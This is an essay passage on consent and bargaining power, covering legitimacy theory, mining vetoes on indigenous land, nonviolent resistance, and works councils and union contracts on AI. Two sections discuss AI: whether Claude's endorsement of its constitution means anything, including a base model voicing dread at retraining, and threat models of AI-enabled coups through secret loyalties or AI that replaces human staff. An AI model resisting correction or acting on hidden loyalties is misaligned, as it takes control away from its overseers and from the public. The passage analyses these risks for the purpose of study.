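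Another objection is that every state would fail this test. Weber thought that rulers always need to justify themselves to the ruled. In a defence of Weber that Rossi discusses, Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene accept that legitimate power may produce its own acceptance. They think it is enough that politicians act in keeping with their community's values and that people see them doing so. They also argue that Williams cannot consistently ask for more. He was a political realist who wanted to derive standards for politics from the nature of politics, not from prior moral principles. If he objects that using power to influence beliefs is wrong, he relies on a moral principle. If he objects that such power is not really political, he assumes his own definition of politics. And he can hardly object that it fails to provide order, since an indoctrinated society may be very orderly.

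Rossi replies to the last of these points that order may disguise a war by one part of a society on another, and that people cannot tell the difference if the regime controls what they know. He accepts that his view casts suspicion on many states and families, and regards this as a merit. Matt Sleat objects that a realist ought to accept that nobody can escape the effects of power. The reply is that one can still find out how far those effects can be reduced.

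This dispute is partly about what realists are entitled to say, and someone willing to appeal to moral principles need not settle it. Greene's best point is that a regime whose subjects share its values can keep order with less brutality and intimidation, which is a real advantage over rule by terror. But this is a merit of the regime, like low taxes, and subjects who were raised to like the regime have not thereby authorised it.

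Aytac argues that Williams's principle, which was meant to detect domination, also flags people who are not dominated. A ruler might discriminate against one group, the outsiders, and thereby create a strong shared identity between himself and everyone else. These insiders accept his rule only because of that identity, so their acceptance is a product of his power and fails the test. Yet he has not coerced them, just as police who arrest a violent man do not coerce a citizen who becomes careless about her safety as a result. If the ruler shares the insiders' bias, he is not manipulating them either.

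Under the proposed repair, acceptance fails to count only if the power alone created it and, as an added condition, the ruler exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question. Acceptance produced by compulsory indoctrination still doesn't count. Neither does acceptance produced by censorship, because censorship deprives readers of information that the ruler keeps for himself, but the insiders' acceptance now counts.

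That result may suit a theory of domination, but it is wrong for a theory of what approval is worth. The insiders approve of the ruler because his own conduct biased them, and Aytac agrees that they formed their belief badly. Their approval would not show whether he was ruling well, and it would restrain him only from treating the outsiders better. Aytac also says that the state might be only partly legitimate, since the outsiders have to be considered separately. It seems better to judge approval by Williams's original principle and treat domination as a further question.

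Finally, the principle may seem to treat people as dupes. The American political scientist James Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s and found much less deception than Gramsci's theory suggests. He reports in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) that poor villagers were respectful to rich farmers in public but called them stingy in private. They also worked slowly, pilfered rice and quietly tried to boycott farmers who had replaced them with combine harvesters. They complied because open defiance was dangerous. Scott argues in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that this is the usual pattern among slaves, serfs and other subordinate groups, and that observers miss it because most of what gets recorded happens in front of the powerful.

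Where Scott is right, the critical theory principle does not apply, because the villagers never accepted the justification. His evidence is a good reason not to infer belief from compliance, but a weaker reason to think that power never shapes belief. The villagers who called a farmer stingy were holding him to a standard of generosity that the rich also professed, and people can resent a mean landlord without doubting that there should be landlords. The principle also does not require an outsider to decide that other people are deluded. A woman brought up to believe that father knows best can ask for herself why she believed it, and she does not insult herself if she concludes that she had no good reason.

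### An AI model's endorsement of its own constitution

The same question arises when an AI model approves of the values its developer gave it. Anthropic trains its model Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and hopes that Claude will come to endorse the document's values on careful reflection. Nick Caputo's 2026 paper *Can Claude consent to its own Constitution?*, which he summarises in Marginal Revolution's *Can AI models consent to their own constitutions?*, reports that Claude endorses the document when evaluators ask. He questions whether this is the reflective agreement Anthropic is looking for or shows only that the training worked.

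Here the power is Anthropic's control over training, and the test is whether Claude would accept the company's reasons without that control. Newey's difficulty is worse in this case, because a citizen whom no regime had indoctrinated would still have opinions, but without this training there would be no Claude to ask. There would be only a base model, a network that has learned to continue text of every kind but has not yet been trained into a particular character. Caputo suggests that a base model provides materials for a point of view but probably not a point of view. He reports that when Anthropic interviewed one, most of its answers were barely coherent, though some expressed dread at what further training would do. Those answers are weak evidence of an objection, because a base model imitates human writing, including stories about machines that fear being changed.

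Asking Claude to reflect adds little, because training also shaped the standards it would use. Caputo notes that Claude models have made this point in Anthropic's welfare evaluations, saying that their endorsement "should be treated as evidence that training has succeeded". The argument is sound even if training produced that remark too.

A developer could, however, train copies of one base model on rival constitutions and ask each copy to compare them, which no one can do with citizens. If most copies preferred the same constitution, including copies trained on its rivals, that would be some evidence in its favor, but if every copy preferred its own, their endorsements would be worthless as evidence about the documents. Caputo thinks a model's endorsement can be meaningful only if the model can really dissent, can compare its constitution with alternatives, and holds its views stably across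 contexts, and if someone outside the company can hold the process to account.

Anthropic concedes that it has much more influence over Claude than parents have over a child, and that it also has a commercial incentive. It maintains that a character formed by training can still be Claude's own, as a person's character is her own although her upbringing formed it. That may be true, but the beliefs of loyal subjects in the one-party state are also their own, and the question is whether the party may cite those beliefs to justify its rule. Anthropic says it wants Claude's endorsement because this is good for Claude and because values that others merely impose are likely to be brittle. An endorsement that fails Williams's test could still serve the second purpose, because robustness depends on whether the values hold under pressure, not on how they got there. But that endorsement could not also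 show that Anthropic chose the right values.

Disagreement would be more informative than agreement, since a model that objects to its constitution is going against its training, although the objection might also come from a flaw in that training. Anthropic says it wants to know if Claude disagrees with the document or does not want to work for the company at all. It already collects feedback from current models and says its approach could change as a result. But Claude has no veto over its own retraining. Anthropic would weigh any change to its approach against its commercial strategy, among other things, and it asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate efforts to correct the model.

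## The right to refuse as bargaining power

The people of northern Savoy won their customs zone because they could have voted no, although nearly all of them voted yes. People who need someone's agreement usually have to offer something for it. How much they have to offer depends on what each side would have without an agreement, and the law determines much of that in advance.

### What each side can withhold

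The classic account is *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), by the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale. Hale argues that when a government protects property, it stops people from taking the owner's things by force and also forbids them to use those things peacefully without his consent. The owner can lift that ban for anyone he likes and charge for doing so. For example, a customer who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying release from a legal duty not to eat them.

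Hale applies the same reasoning to a man who owns nothing. No law forbids him to eat, but other people own all the food in the community, the land on which he might grow some, and the machines with which he might make goods to sell. He therefore has to work for some employer. But employers also need workers, and a worker can threaten to leave. Hale says that a master feeds his slaves because hungry slaves work badly, whereas an employer who pays more than subsistence does so out of generosity or because he fears that his workers will go elsewhere. Hale concludes that income is "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons".

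Hale thought that nearly all incomes rest on coercion, good wages included, and he did not mean the word as a criticism. He also thought that giving a union control of a factory would only transfer the owner's power to the union. *Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay critical of his modern followers, notes that progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives both use his argument to indict capitalism, a conclusion it cannot support by itself. One may also doubt that a peanut seller coerces anybody. But Hale's main point does not depend on the word "coercion". When legislators decide who owns what, they also decide what each person can threaten to withhold, and that affects the terms of every later agreement.

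The law can protect what people have more or less strongly. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes property rules from liability rules. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must buy it at a price the owner accepts, so the owner has a veto. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the thing without the owner's agreement if he pays a price set by a court or other public body. A property rule protects a house against a neighbour who wants to buy it, but only a liability rule protects it against a government that wants to build a road there. The owner can't keep the house by refusing the official price, even if he thinks it is absurdly low.

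Liability rules are useful when bargaining is expensive. If a railway has to cross a thousand farms, bargaining with every farmer may cost more than the line is worth. As *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains, a liability rule lets the party who values the land more take it and pay damages without negotiating first. But the farmers lose any chance to share in the railway's profit. Calabresi and Melamed make a similar point with two neighbours, one who likes noise and one who likes silence. If the law permits noise, the one who likes silence has to pay for quiet, and if it forbids noise, the other has to pay for permission. They may reach a sensible bargain under either rule, but the choice of rule makes one of them richer.

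### A mine and a community

The mathematician John Nash gave a way to calculate such bargains in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each party has an outside option, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, such as that parties in identical positions should do equally well. He proved that only one outcome meets them all, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. When the parties can pay each other in money and have equal bargaining power, each gets its outside option plus half the surplus, which is the total value of an agreement to both parties minus the sum of their outside options.

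Suppose a mine is worth 100 to a firm and costs a nearby community 30 in damaged land and water, so its net value to the two together is 70. If the firm would get F and the community C without a deal, and they split the gain from a deal evenly, the community ends with C + (70 − F − C)/2. The community's payoff therefore depends heavily on what it can do if it dislikes the offer.

| Legal position | Firm's outside option | Community's outside option | Firm pays | Firm ends with | Community ends with |
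|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 100 | −30 | 0 | 100 | −30 |
| No veto, compensation fixed at 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Free veto | 0 | 0 | 65 | 35 | 35 |
| Veto, but refusing costs 20 | 0 | −20 | 55 | 45 | 25 |
| Veto, but refusing costs 90 | 0 | −90 | 20 | 80 | −10 |

With no veto, the firm can dig whatever the community thinks, so it has no reason to pay. With a free veto, the mine opens only if both agree. The surplus is the full 70, and the firm has to pay 65, which covers the damage of 30 and gives the community half the surplus. A liability rule with accurate compensation falls in between, since the community neither loses nor gains.

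The community says yes in every case, just as patients signed consent forms both at the hospital that respected refusals and at the one that ignored them. If it has no veto, it may as well sign any form it is given. If refusing would mean a loss of 90, perhaps because the government would close the clinic and stop repairing the road, it agrees to a mine that leaves it worse off than if nobody had found the ore.

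For each extra unit that refusal costs the community, its payment falls by half a unit. At a cost of 70, the payment just covers the damage. At 130, the firm pays nothing and the community ends with −30, the same as if it had no veto. A government that wants the mine can therefore make refusal expensive instead of repealing the veto, much as some websites charge visitors who decline tracking.

The even split is an assumption, and a large company may well bargain better than a village. Suppose the firm can make one final offer that the community must take or leave. With a free veto, the community will still refuse anything below about 30, so it ends near zero, which is much worse than 35 but much better than −30.

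A veto can also decide whether the mine opens at all. If the damage were 130 instead of 30, the mine would do more harm than good, and a community with a free veto would refuse. Without the veto, it would have to pay the firm 115, by the same formula, to stay away. If it couldn't raise the money, the mine would open.

### Where the model goes wrong

The calculation assumes that both sides know what the mine is worth, but in practice the firm has the geologists. If it convinces the community that the ore is worth only 50, a seemingly even split gives the community 40, and the firm keeps 60. If the community instead believes the ore is worth 200, it will ask for 115, which is more than the firm can afford, and both lose a deal that would have helped them.

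Hold-outs are another difficulty. Suppose five landowners each have a veto and each would suffer damage of 6. If all six parties share the surplus evenly, the firm keeps less than 12. A firm that expects to spend 20 on exploration before it can open a mine will anticipate this and never explore, so the landowners get nothing. Giving the veto to a single body that speaks for all five solves this problem, but the people who agree to the mine may then not be the ones it harms. If a council shares the 65 equally among a hundred households while all the damage falls on the ten beside the pit, each of those ten receives 0.65 for damage of 3.

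Finally, some people refuse without seeking a better offer. For the owners of a sacred site, there may be no payment that would make up for its loss. The model can represent this only as a very high cost. It correctly predicts that they will refuse, but it treats their refusal as a failure to agree on a price.

### Consent and consultation on indigenous land

Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that people give without pressure, before a project starts and with a proper understanding of it. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) requires states to consult indigenous peoples to obtain this consent before approving projects that affect their land. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement gives them a veto. Australia has one system with a veto and another without, which makes it a good place to test the model.

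About half of the Northern Territory is Aboriginal land under a 1976 Act, and a company needs the traditional owners' consent to explore there. The Northern Land Council's *Mining Exploration and Production* quotes Justice Woodward, whose inquiry preceded the Act, as saying that refusing Aboriginal people the right to prevent mining would "deny the reality of their land rights". Native title, which Australian courts first recognised in 1992, now covers more than 43 per cent of the country's land. It gives its holders a right to negotiate with mining companies but no veto.

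Owners with a veto have often agreed to mining. Central Land Council and Northern Land Council's *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (2020) states that agreements underpin every major mine in the Territory except McArthur River. Mines on Aboriginal land produce more than 80 per cent of the value of the Territory's minerals, according to Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements*. So the veto has not ended mining, as its opponents feared it would. But these figures leave out refusals, and the councils that negotiate the agreements have an interest in showing that the Act works. Central Land Council and Northern Land Council's later *Draft Northern Territory Minerals Industry Plan* (2024) reports that some owners are reluctant to allow mining because of "woeful royalties", risks to sacred sites and badly managed old mines.

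The number of agreements the councils list does not show how many they could have refused. In 1978 the Northern Land Council signed what it calls the first mining agreement of its kind in Australia, for the Ranger uranium mine. But Parliament had exempted Ranger from the veto, and a government inquiry had concluded that the opposition of the Mirarr, the traditional owners, should not prevail. The council could bargain over terms but could not have stopped the mine.

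Elsewhere in the Territory, owners can veto exploration, but if they consent to it, they cannot refuse a later mine. This protects the company, which might otherwise spend millions finding ore and then face owners who could demand a large share of its value. But the owners must decide before anyone knows whether there is any ore or how big the mine would be. The *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment Act (No. 3) 1987* (1987) also provides separately for cases of national interest and bars further applications for certain periods. That bar makes refusing less of a burden, since a company can't keep asking until the owners are tired of saying no.

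Under native title, the parties must negotiate in good faith, but after six months any of them can ask an arbitrator, usually the National Native Title Tribunal, to decide. In *The Future Act Regime in Australian Native Title*, Lucas examined 515 such decisions made between 1994 and 2023. The tribunal allowed the project without conditions in 375 cases, allowed it with conditions in 137 and refused it in three. The same tribunal member made all three refusals, between 2009 and 2011. Conditions have included a heritage survey and a liaison committee. Lucas thinks the conditions often repeat what the law already required.

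These cases are not typical of all projects, because 79 per cent of applications were withdrawn before any decision, but they matter because everyone who negotiates knows how arbitration is likely to end. If a native title group holds out, the mine will almost certainly go ahead anyway, and the group will probably get less money, since the tribunal cannot award royalties or a share of profits. Unsurprisingly, only one of the 81 arbitration applications in the last five years of Lucas's data came from the native title side.

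In 2009 two members of the tribunal's staff, Christopher Sumner and Lisa Wright, answered criticism that the tribunal favoured developers. They argued that the critics were really objecting to Parliament's choices, and that native title groups often gave the tribunal too little evidence on the matters it had to consider. Their explanation may clear the tribunal of bias, but it makes little difference to a group's bargaining position whether its refusal fails because of the arbitrator, the statute or the cost of gathering evidence.

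The Central Land Council says it has negotiated native title agreements that protect sacred sites and offer reasonable financial terms, although on these numbers the model predicts that companies will pay native title holders almost nothing. Delay probably explains much of the difference. Lucas found a median of about two years between the first notice of a project and an arbitration application. If that delay costs the firm in the example 20, its outside option falls from 100 to 80, and it will pay 10 to avoid the wait. Companies may also care about their reputation or about future dealings with the same people.

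Objections to fast-track approvals also suggest that a right to delay a project gives some bargaining power, though much less than a right to stop it. Governments use an "expedited procedure" for work they regard as low-impact, mainly mineral exploration. An objection removes a project from the fast track only if it succeeds, but resolving it always takes time. In 2021 and 2022, native title groups objected to 64 per cent of expedited procedure notices, and 46 per cent of the objections ended in an agreement.

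The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Fulfilling the Promise of Mabo* (2026) finds that the option of arbitration creates "significant structural imbalances" that can seriously disadvantage native title holders, and that the statutory compensation scheme has awarded them nothing for projects of this kind in 32 years. Compensation is supposed to protect owners who have no veto, but if nobody pays under this liability rule, they are no better off than with no right at all. Torre (2026), in *Billions owed*, quotes the National Native Title Council's claim that tens of billions of dollars are owed. The commission would keep arbitration but would allow a project only if fair and timely redress could make up for its effects, unless a compelling national need required otherwise. In the example, that would raise the community from −30 to about zero.

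*Regulatory outcomes and the mining sector* (2025), a larger study by Lisa Nicole Mills, Jennifer Stewart and Graeme Auld, covers 409 Australian mining applications between 2000 and 2020. Indigenous land claims had no bearing on how long approval took, how many conditions regulators imposed or how often companies withdrew. Reviews took longer and companies withdrew more often where a mine competed with farming. These findings don't show that indigenous rights make no difference to mining, because the study covered only federal environmental review, which is separate from native title negotiations, and most of the claims presumably carried no veto. The result is what one would expect if a claim without a veto gives regulators and companies little reason to act differently.

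Peru's law on prior consultation gives communities no veto either. Congress passed it unanimously in August 2011, after a conflict at Bagua in the Amazon killed 33 people, including police officers, according to the environmental network WECAN. The state must consult indigenous peoples before it approves a measure that directly affects them, and any agreement binds both sides. If they do not agree, the state makes the final decision.

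Officials also have considerable control over whether a consultation happens. In *Prior Consultation in Latin American Extractives*, Jaskoski studied three conflicts over mining, oil and gas in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru. She found that state agencies had ignored projects' effects and indigenous land rights so they could deny that the affected areas overlapped indigenous territory. This meant they did not have to consult anyone, and a community that is not consulted in such a case cannot even impose a delay.

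AS/COA (2015), a forum with close ties to business, was cautiously optimistic about Peru. It cited the number of consultations held in a few years and noted that most officials, companies and civil society groups accepted the right as legitimate, even while resisting parts of it. That acceptance may matter in the long run, but a state that always makes the final decision can hold any number of consultations without changing a project. The better measure is how many projects it dropped or redesigned as a result.

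The protesters at Bagua had no legal veto, but within weeks Congress repealed two of the decrees they had opposed. *Unraveling a Political Technology* (2025), an article on consent in Peruvian oil and mining, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the strength of indigenous organisations. In the model's terms, a well-organised community can lower the company's outside option regardless of the law. The Australian political scientist Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh argues for a legal veto on the grounds that communities that cannot refuse will protest and sue, which will slow the mining of minerals needed for renewable energy. If he is right, some companies would also do better under a veto, since it would give them someone to make a deal with.

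### Agreements that give up later refusals

Traditional owners who consent to exploration lose their say over the mine. The British political theorist Carole Pateman argues in *The Sexual Contract* (1988) that employment and marriage contracts work similarly. People are free to refuse before they sign, but signing puts them under someone else's authority.

Pateman argues that an employment contract creates subordination, however freely the worker signed it, because he can't hand over his labour and go home. The employer can use it only if the worker is there and does as he is told, so in her view the employer buys the right to command him during working hours. She rejects the usual view that a worker sells his labour and otherwise remains his own master.

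Marriage was once a much stronger example. In England before the reforms of the late nineteenth century, a woman could turn down a suitor, but if she married him, she lost control of most of her property and earnings, and the law set most of the terms of the marriage. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale wrote that a wife had given her husband a sexual consent "which she cannot retract", and English courts did not reject that doctrine until 1991. A woman's bargaining power was therefore greatest before the wedding, but even then she could not easily refuse if she had few other ways to support herself.

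Pateman is right that a valid yes can create authority, but less convincing when she blames contract itself. An English marriage still begins with an agreement, but a wife can now keep her own property, refuse sex and divorce. Legislators and judges removed the husband's authority by giving her back the power to refuse. Likewise, a worker who can turn down a dangerous task without being dismissed has the same kind of contract as one who cannot, but his employer has less power over him.

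In *Private Government* (2017), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that it is private when those who take the orders have no say in how it runs. By this definition, most American workplaces are private governments. Employers can generally dismiss workers for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, and in many states they can dismiss them for political activity outside work.

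The usual reply is that workers can leave. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more authority over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, since all either the employer or the customer can do is take his business elsewhere. Anderson answers that this is like saying Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate. Hume made a similar reply to Locke about the poor peasant. But changing jobs is usually easier than changing countries, and how much easier depends on what other jobs are available.

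Hale had already written that an employer's threat to withhold wages works in proportion to the difficulty of finding another job. Suppose a worker produces 100 for a firm that cannot replace him. If his only alternative is unemployment, worth 10 to him, an even split of the surplus gives him a wage of 55. If a rival offers him 60, the same split gives him 80. But if his alternative is again worth 10 and the firm could make 80 by hiring someone else, his wage falls to 15. A good alternative job therefore restrains an employer, especially when workers are scarce.

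A worker's right to refuse a job can influence an employer's orders as well as wages. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a reply published with Anderson's lectures, argues that firms compete for workers partly by treating them decently. This is probably true of conditions workers can learn about before they join. Competition helps less if every employer in the trade has the same rule, such as allowing guards to search workers' bags at the end of a shift. A contract can also limit workers' alternatives, as when an employee promises not to work for a competitor.

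Even a worker with an excellent offer from another firm can usually refuse only the whole job. If he objects to one order, he must obey it or risk losing everything else he likes about working there. His departure may also do a large firm very little harm, which is one reason workers strike together.

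## Collective withdrawal of consent

A government can lose one taxpayer as easily as a large firm can lose one worker, but it can't survive losing them all. The French judge Étienne de La Boétie (1530–1563), in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, asks how a single tyrant can oppress so many towns when he has only two eyes and two hands, like anyone else. He answers that the tyrant's subjects lend him theirs. They spy for him, fight for him and pay for it all, so he will fall, like a giant statue that has lost its pedestal, if they stop supporting him, and they don't have to attack him.

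La Boétie thinks people go on supporting a tyrant partly out of habit. The first generation submits to force, but their descendants obey willingly because they have known nothing else, which is close to what Hume said two centuries later. People also support the tyrant for profit. La Boétie describes five or six favourites around the tyrant, six hundred people who profit under them, and six thousand more who hold posts under the six hundred. This makes La Boétie's advice to withdraw support harder to follow, because the people whose help the tyrant needs most are often the ones he pays best.

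The theory depends on cooperation, which includes acquiescence, rather than on consent in the strict sense. A taxpayer who detests the tyrant pays as much as one who admires him. People who withdraw their cooperation can therefore bring down a ruler whose power they never agreed to.

### Sharp's sources of power

The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1928–2018) turned the collective withdrawal of consent into a method for resistance movements. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* lists the sources of a ruler's power, each of which people can refuse to supply.

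| Source | What it gives the ruler | How people can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People believe they ought to obey | They publicly deny his right to rule |
| Human resources | Enough people obey and help him | Crowds ignore a curfew |
| Skills and knowledge | Trained people keep the state running | Clerks, engineers and judges stop work |
| Intangible factors | Habit and ideology make obedience seem normal | Open defiance breaks the habit |
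| Material resources | He has money, fuel and transport | Taxpayers withhold money and oil workers strike |
| Sanctions | Fear of punishment deters disobedience | Police and soldiers ignore orders |

Sharp uses "authority" to mean people's belief in the ruler's right to rule, whether or not he has that right. In a text from the Albert Einstein Institution, which he founded, he writes that it is enough for people to see the ruler as superior. The last row matters most to his argument because it answers the objection that a ruler can simply use force. A ruler cannot imprison anyone without jailers, so force also depends on cooperation.

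The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 fits the theory well. Strikes by oil workers cut off much of the Shah's income, and his government collapsed when the army declared itself neutral. Withdrawing cooperation had changed who held power, but many of the people who did it gained little control over the new rulers and soon lived under clerical rule they had not wanted.

*Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), a review essay by the social scientist Brian Martin, argues that Sharp's division between rulers and subjects leaves out much of how capitalism, bureaucracy and patriarchy work. In a bureaucracy, for example, most people take orders from some colleagues and give orders to others. A tenant who can't afford the rent anywhere in her city may have no particular ruler to disobey.

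A worse problem for some oppressed groups is that nobody needs their cooperation. If settlers want a people's land and bring their own labourers, they lose nothing when the inhabitants refuse to work. A ruler who sells oil and hires foreign soldiers may need little from his own subjects. Sharp could reply that the settlers and the soldiers might still refuse. That is true, but it means that the oppressed have to rely on other people to refuse.

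### How often campaigns succeed

The American political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth collected data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted only campaigns with at least a thousand participants, and classified each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. To count as a success, a campaign had to achieve its stated goal within about a year of its peak and have a clear effect on the outcome. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2009) reports that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

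In their later book of the same name, Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to participation. More people are able and willing to join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a large campaign can more easily separate a regime from the people it relies on. Soldiers may also hesitate to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives.

But campaigns don't choose their methods at random. Organisers who expect the army to hold its fire may march, while those who expect a massacre may take up arms, and the second group might have lost either way. Chenoweth and Stephan partly address this. According to Peter Levine's notes on their book, they found that nonviolence improved a campaign's chances when other factors were equal, and that among campaigns that faced a crackdown, the nonviolent ones were six times as likely to succeed. But researchers can hold constant only what they have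 measured, and it is very hard to measure whether soldiers will obey an order before it is given. The comparison is good evidence that unarmed campaigns can defeat governments, but weaker evidence that a given armed movement would have done better unarmed.

Nonviolent campaigns have since succeeded less often. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that fewer than 34 per cent had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8 per cent of violent campaigns. She notes that nonviolent campaigns had become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. They also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes. On Sharp's theory, the shift away from strikes should matter a great deal, because people who protest but keep working withhold very little from the ruler.

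### Why one refusal usually fails

Suppose a ruler has ten tax collectors and needs at least six of them to bring in enough money to survive. If one refuses, the ruler dismisses him and the other nine carry on. If five refuse, the ruler falls. One collector's refusal therefore changes the outcome only if exactly four others refuse. If fewer do, he loses his job and the ruler stays in power. If more do, the ruler would have fallen without him. So all ten may keep working even if they all want the ruler gone.

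The American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on who is willing to go first. Suppose each of ten tax collectors will refuse to work once a certain number of others have refused, and these numbers run from zero to nine. The boldest refuses alone, the next joins him because one person has refused, the third joins because two have, and soon nobody is collecting taxes. But if the second collector waits for two refusals instead of one, the boldest refuses, nobody follows, and he loses his job. The collectors' opinions are almost the same in both cases, but in the second an outsider would probably think that nine of them supported the ruler.

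This is one reason governments ban meetings and make an example of the first person to disobey. The collectors could protect themselves with a pledge to refuse that takes effect only when five of them have signed it. Nobody would then have to refuse first, but they would need a way to hold each other to the pledge.

### Works councils and union contracts

German employees can refuse some technology through an elected works council. Under the Works Constitution Act (*BetrVG*), an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". As the law firm Noerr explains in *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the Federal Labour Court applies this to any device suitable for monitoring, whatever its purpose.

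Another law firm's guide, Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), warns employers that a court may halt the introduction of an AI system, or suspend one already in use, until they complete the required process. A court may also decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

The Act also helps a council refuse and makes it harder for an employer to bypass the council. Employers may not penalise council members for their work. A council that has to assess an AI system can call in an expert at the employer's expense. Employees cannot waive their rights under an agreement with the council unless the council approves, so a manager cannot undo the agreement by asking each of them to sign a form.

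However, the council does not have a full veto. If it and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides for them. Each side appoints half the members, and an independent chair votes only if they tie. In Australia, an arbitrator also makes the final decision on mines on native title land, and almost always lets them go ahead. A works council is probably in a better position, since it chooses half the committee, but it can only be sure of stopping the employer from acting alone.

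The council has less power over job losses than over monitoring. If an employer uses AI to reorganise the business, the council can insist on a plan to compensate employees who lose out, but not on a compromise about the reorganisation itself. It also may not call a strike, although a union can.

German politicians are now reconsidering these rules. The governing coalition wants to let employers introduce AI more quickly, and Covington expects unions and employers' associations to propose changes. In September 2026 dpa-AFX reported that employers wanted to restrict works councils' involvement in certain cases. By December the national federations of unions and employers had agreed on the opportunities AI offers but not on the councils' role, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). Schulze's *Koalitionsvereinbarung vor Umsetzung* (2026) reports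 that the labour minister has drafted a bill that would strengthen the councils but also allow longer fixed-term contracts. Workers hoping to have such a contract renewed may be reluctant to object.

Klengel argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils will also need standards that apply across companies. A council bargains only with its own employer, who may have bought the software from a firm that sells the same product to thousands of other employers.

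American screenwriters won protections against AI by refusing to work. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The resulting contract allows writers to use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require them to. Companies must tell writers if any material they give them came from AI. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a company also cannot give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. A screenwriter who demanded these terms alone would probably have lost the job to another writer.

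Michigan Public (2023) reported that 99 per cent of the members who voted approved the contract. Unions call such a vote ratification, but it differs from approving something already done, because the members could have rejected the deal and gone back on strike.

The guild renewed the contract in April 2026, by 4,282 votes to 456, after talks that AP (2026) called surprisingly smooth and quick. The studios may have settled faster because they remembered the strike. The new contract keeps the 2023 protections and makes a modest addition on AI. According to the WGA's summary, companies must notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The guild cannot veto the licence, but it still reserves the right to argue that such training is unlawful. The contract runs until May 1, 2030. Since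 union contracts usually rule out strikes during their term, the writers have probably given up their strongest form of refusal until then.

### If rulers no longer need people

Strikes work because employers need workers, and Sharp's theory assumes that rulers need subjects. Anthropic's constitution for Claude raises the possibility that AI will end this dependence. People trying to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and they failed when enough soldiers and officials refused. If AI systems can do the same work, those refusals will no longer matter.

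Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them, that someone could build secret loyalties into systems others rely on, and that a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI. Davidson adds in an interview with 80,000 Hours that countries have needed healthy and empowered citizens to compete with one another. AI could remove that reason for treating people well.

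AI does not have to replace everyone for this to happen. Suppose software allows two tax collectors to do the work of six. The ruler now needs only two of his ten collectors, so he survives unless nine refuse, and he can afford to pay his two favourites very well. He would still depend on the people who maintain the computers and supply the electricity, but a few well-paid technicians are much easier to keep loyal than an army. Machines may also take longer to replace riot police than clerks or informers.

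Anthropic responds by asking Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. Claude must never assist the most severe and flagrant attempts, and must use its judgement about the rest. If the training works, these refusals could have one advantage over human ones, because every copy of the model would refuse without waiting for another to go first.

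A California Law Review essay, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, observes that people normally reserve this kind of conscientious objection for those with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. But Claude's refusal could stop a coup even if Claude has no conscience, provided the refusal is reliable and the plotters have no other model to use.

More seriously, whoever trains the model can remove the refusal. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user project almira objects that Claude's values exist "at the pleasure of a corporate entity" and asks who would enforce its refusals if control of the company changed. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not address who is in charge of amending the constitution, though he thinks it is too early to make it difficult to amend. The constitution also does not fully cover some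 of Anthropic's specialised models.

A ruler who wants ten thousand soldiers to fire on a crowd has to persuade or frighten people with different parents, friends and beliefs, while a developer can change every copy of a model by retraining it once. Claude is not supposed to resist retraining, even to prevent a disaster. This rule makes sense because a model that could resist would be dangerous if its values were bad. But it means Claude's refusal is a check mainly on the people who use the model, and much less on the company that trains it.

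The engineers who would have to retrain the model could still refuse, as long as the company needs them. Davidson and his co-authors also want outsiders to audit AI systems for secret loyalties, and they want more than one institution to have access to the most capable systems. Auditors would have to check the version that people actually use, since a developer could retrain a model after it passes the audit.

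## Consent in hospitals: why patients sign

Under English law, any competent adult can stop an operation on herself by refusing it, and she does not need a reason that her doctors would accept. She can do this alone, whereas a worker who refuses an order without a union behind him may lose his job. Even so, some patients sign the form and have an operation they do not want.

### Women who signed against their wishes

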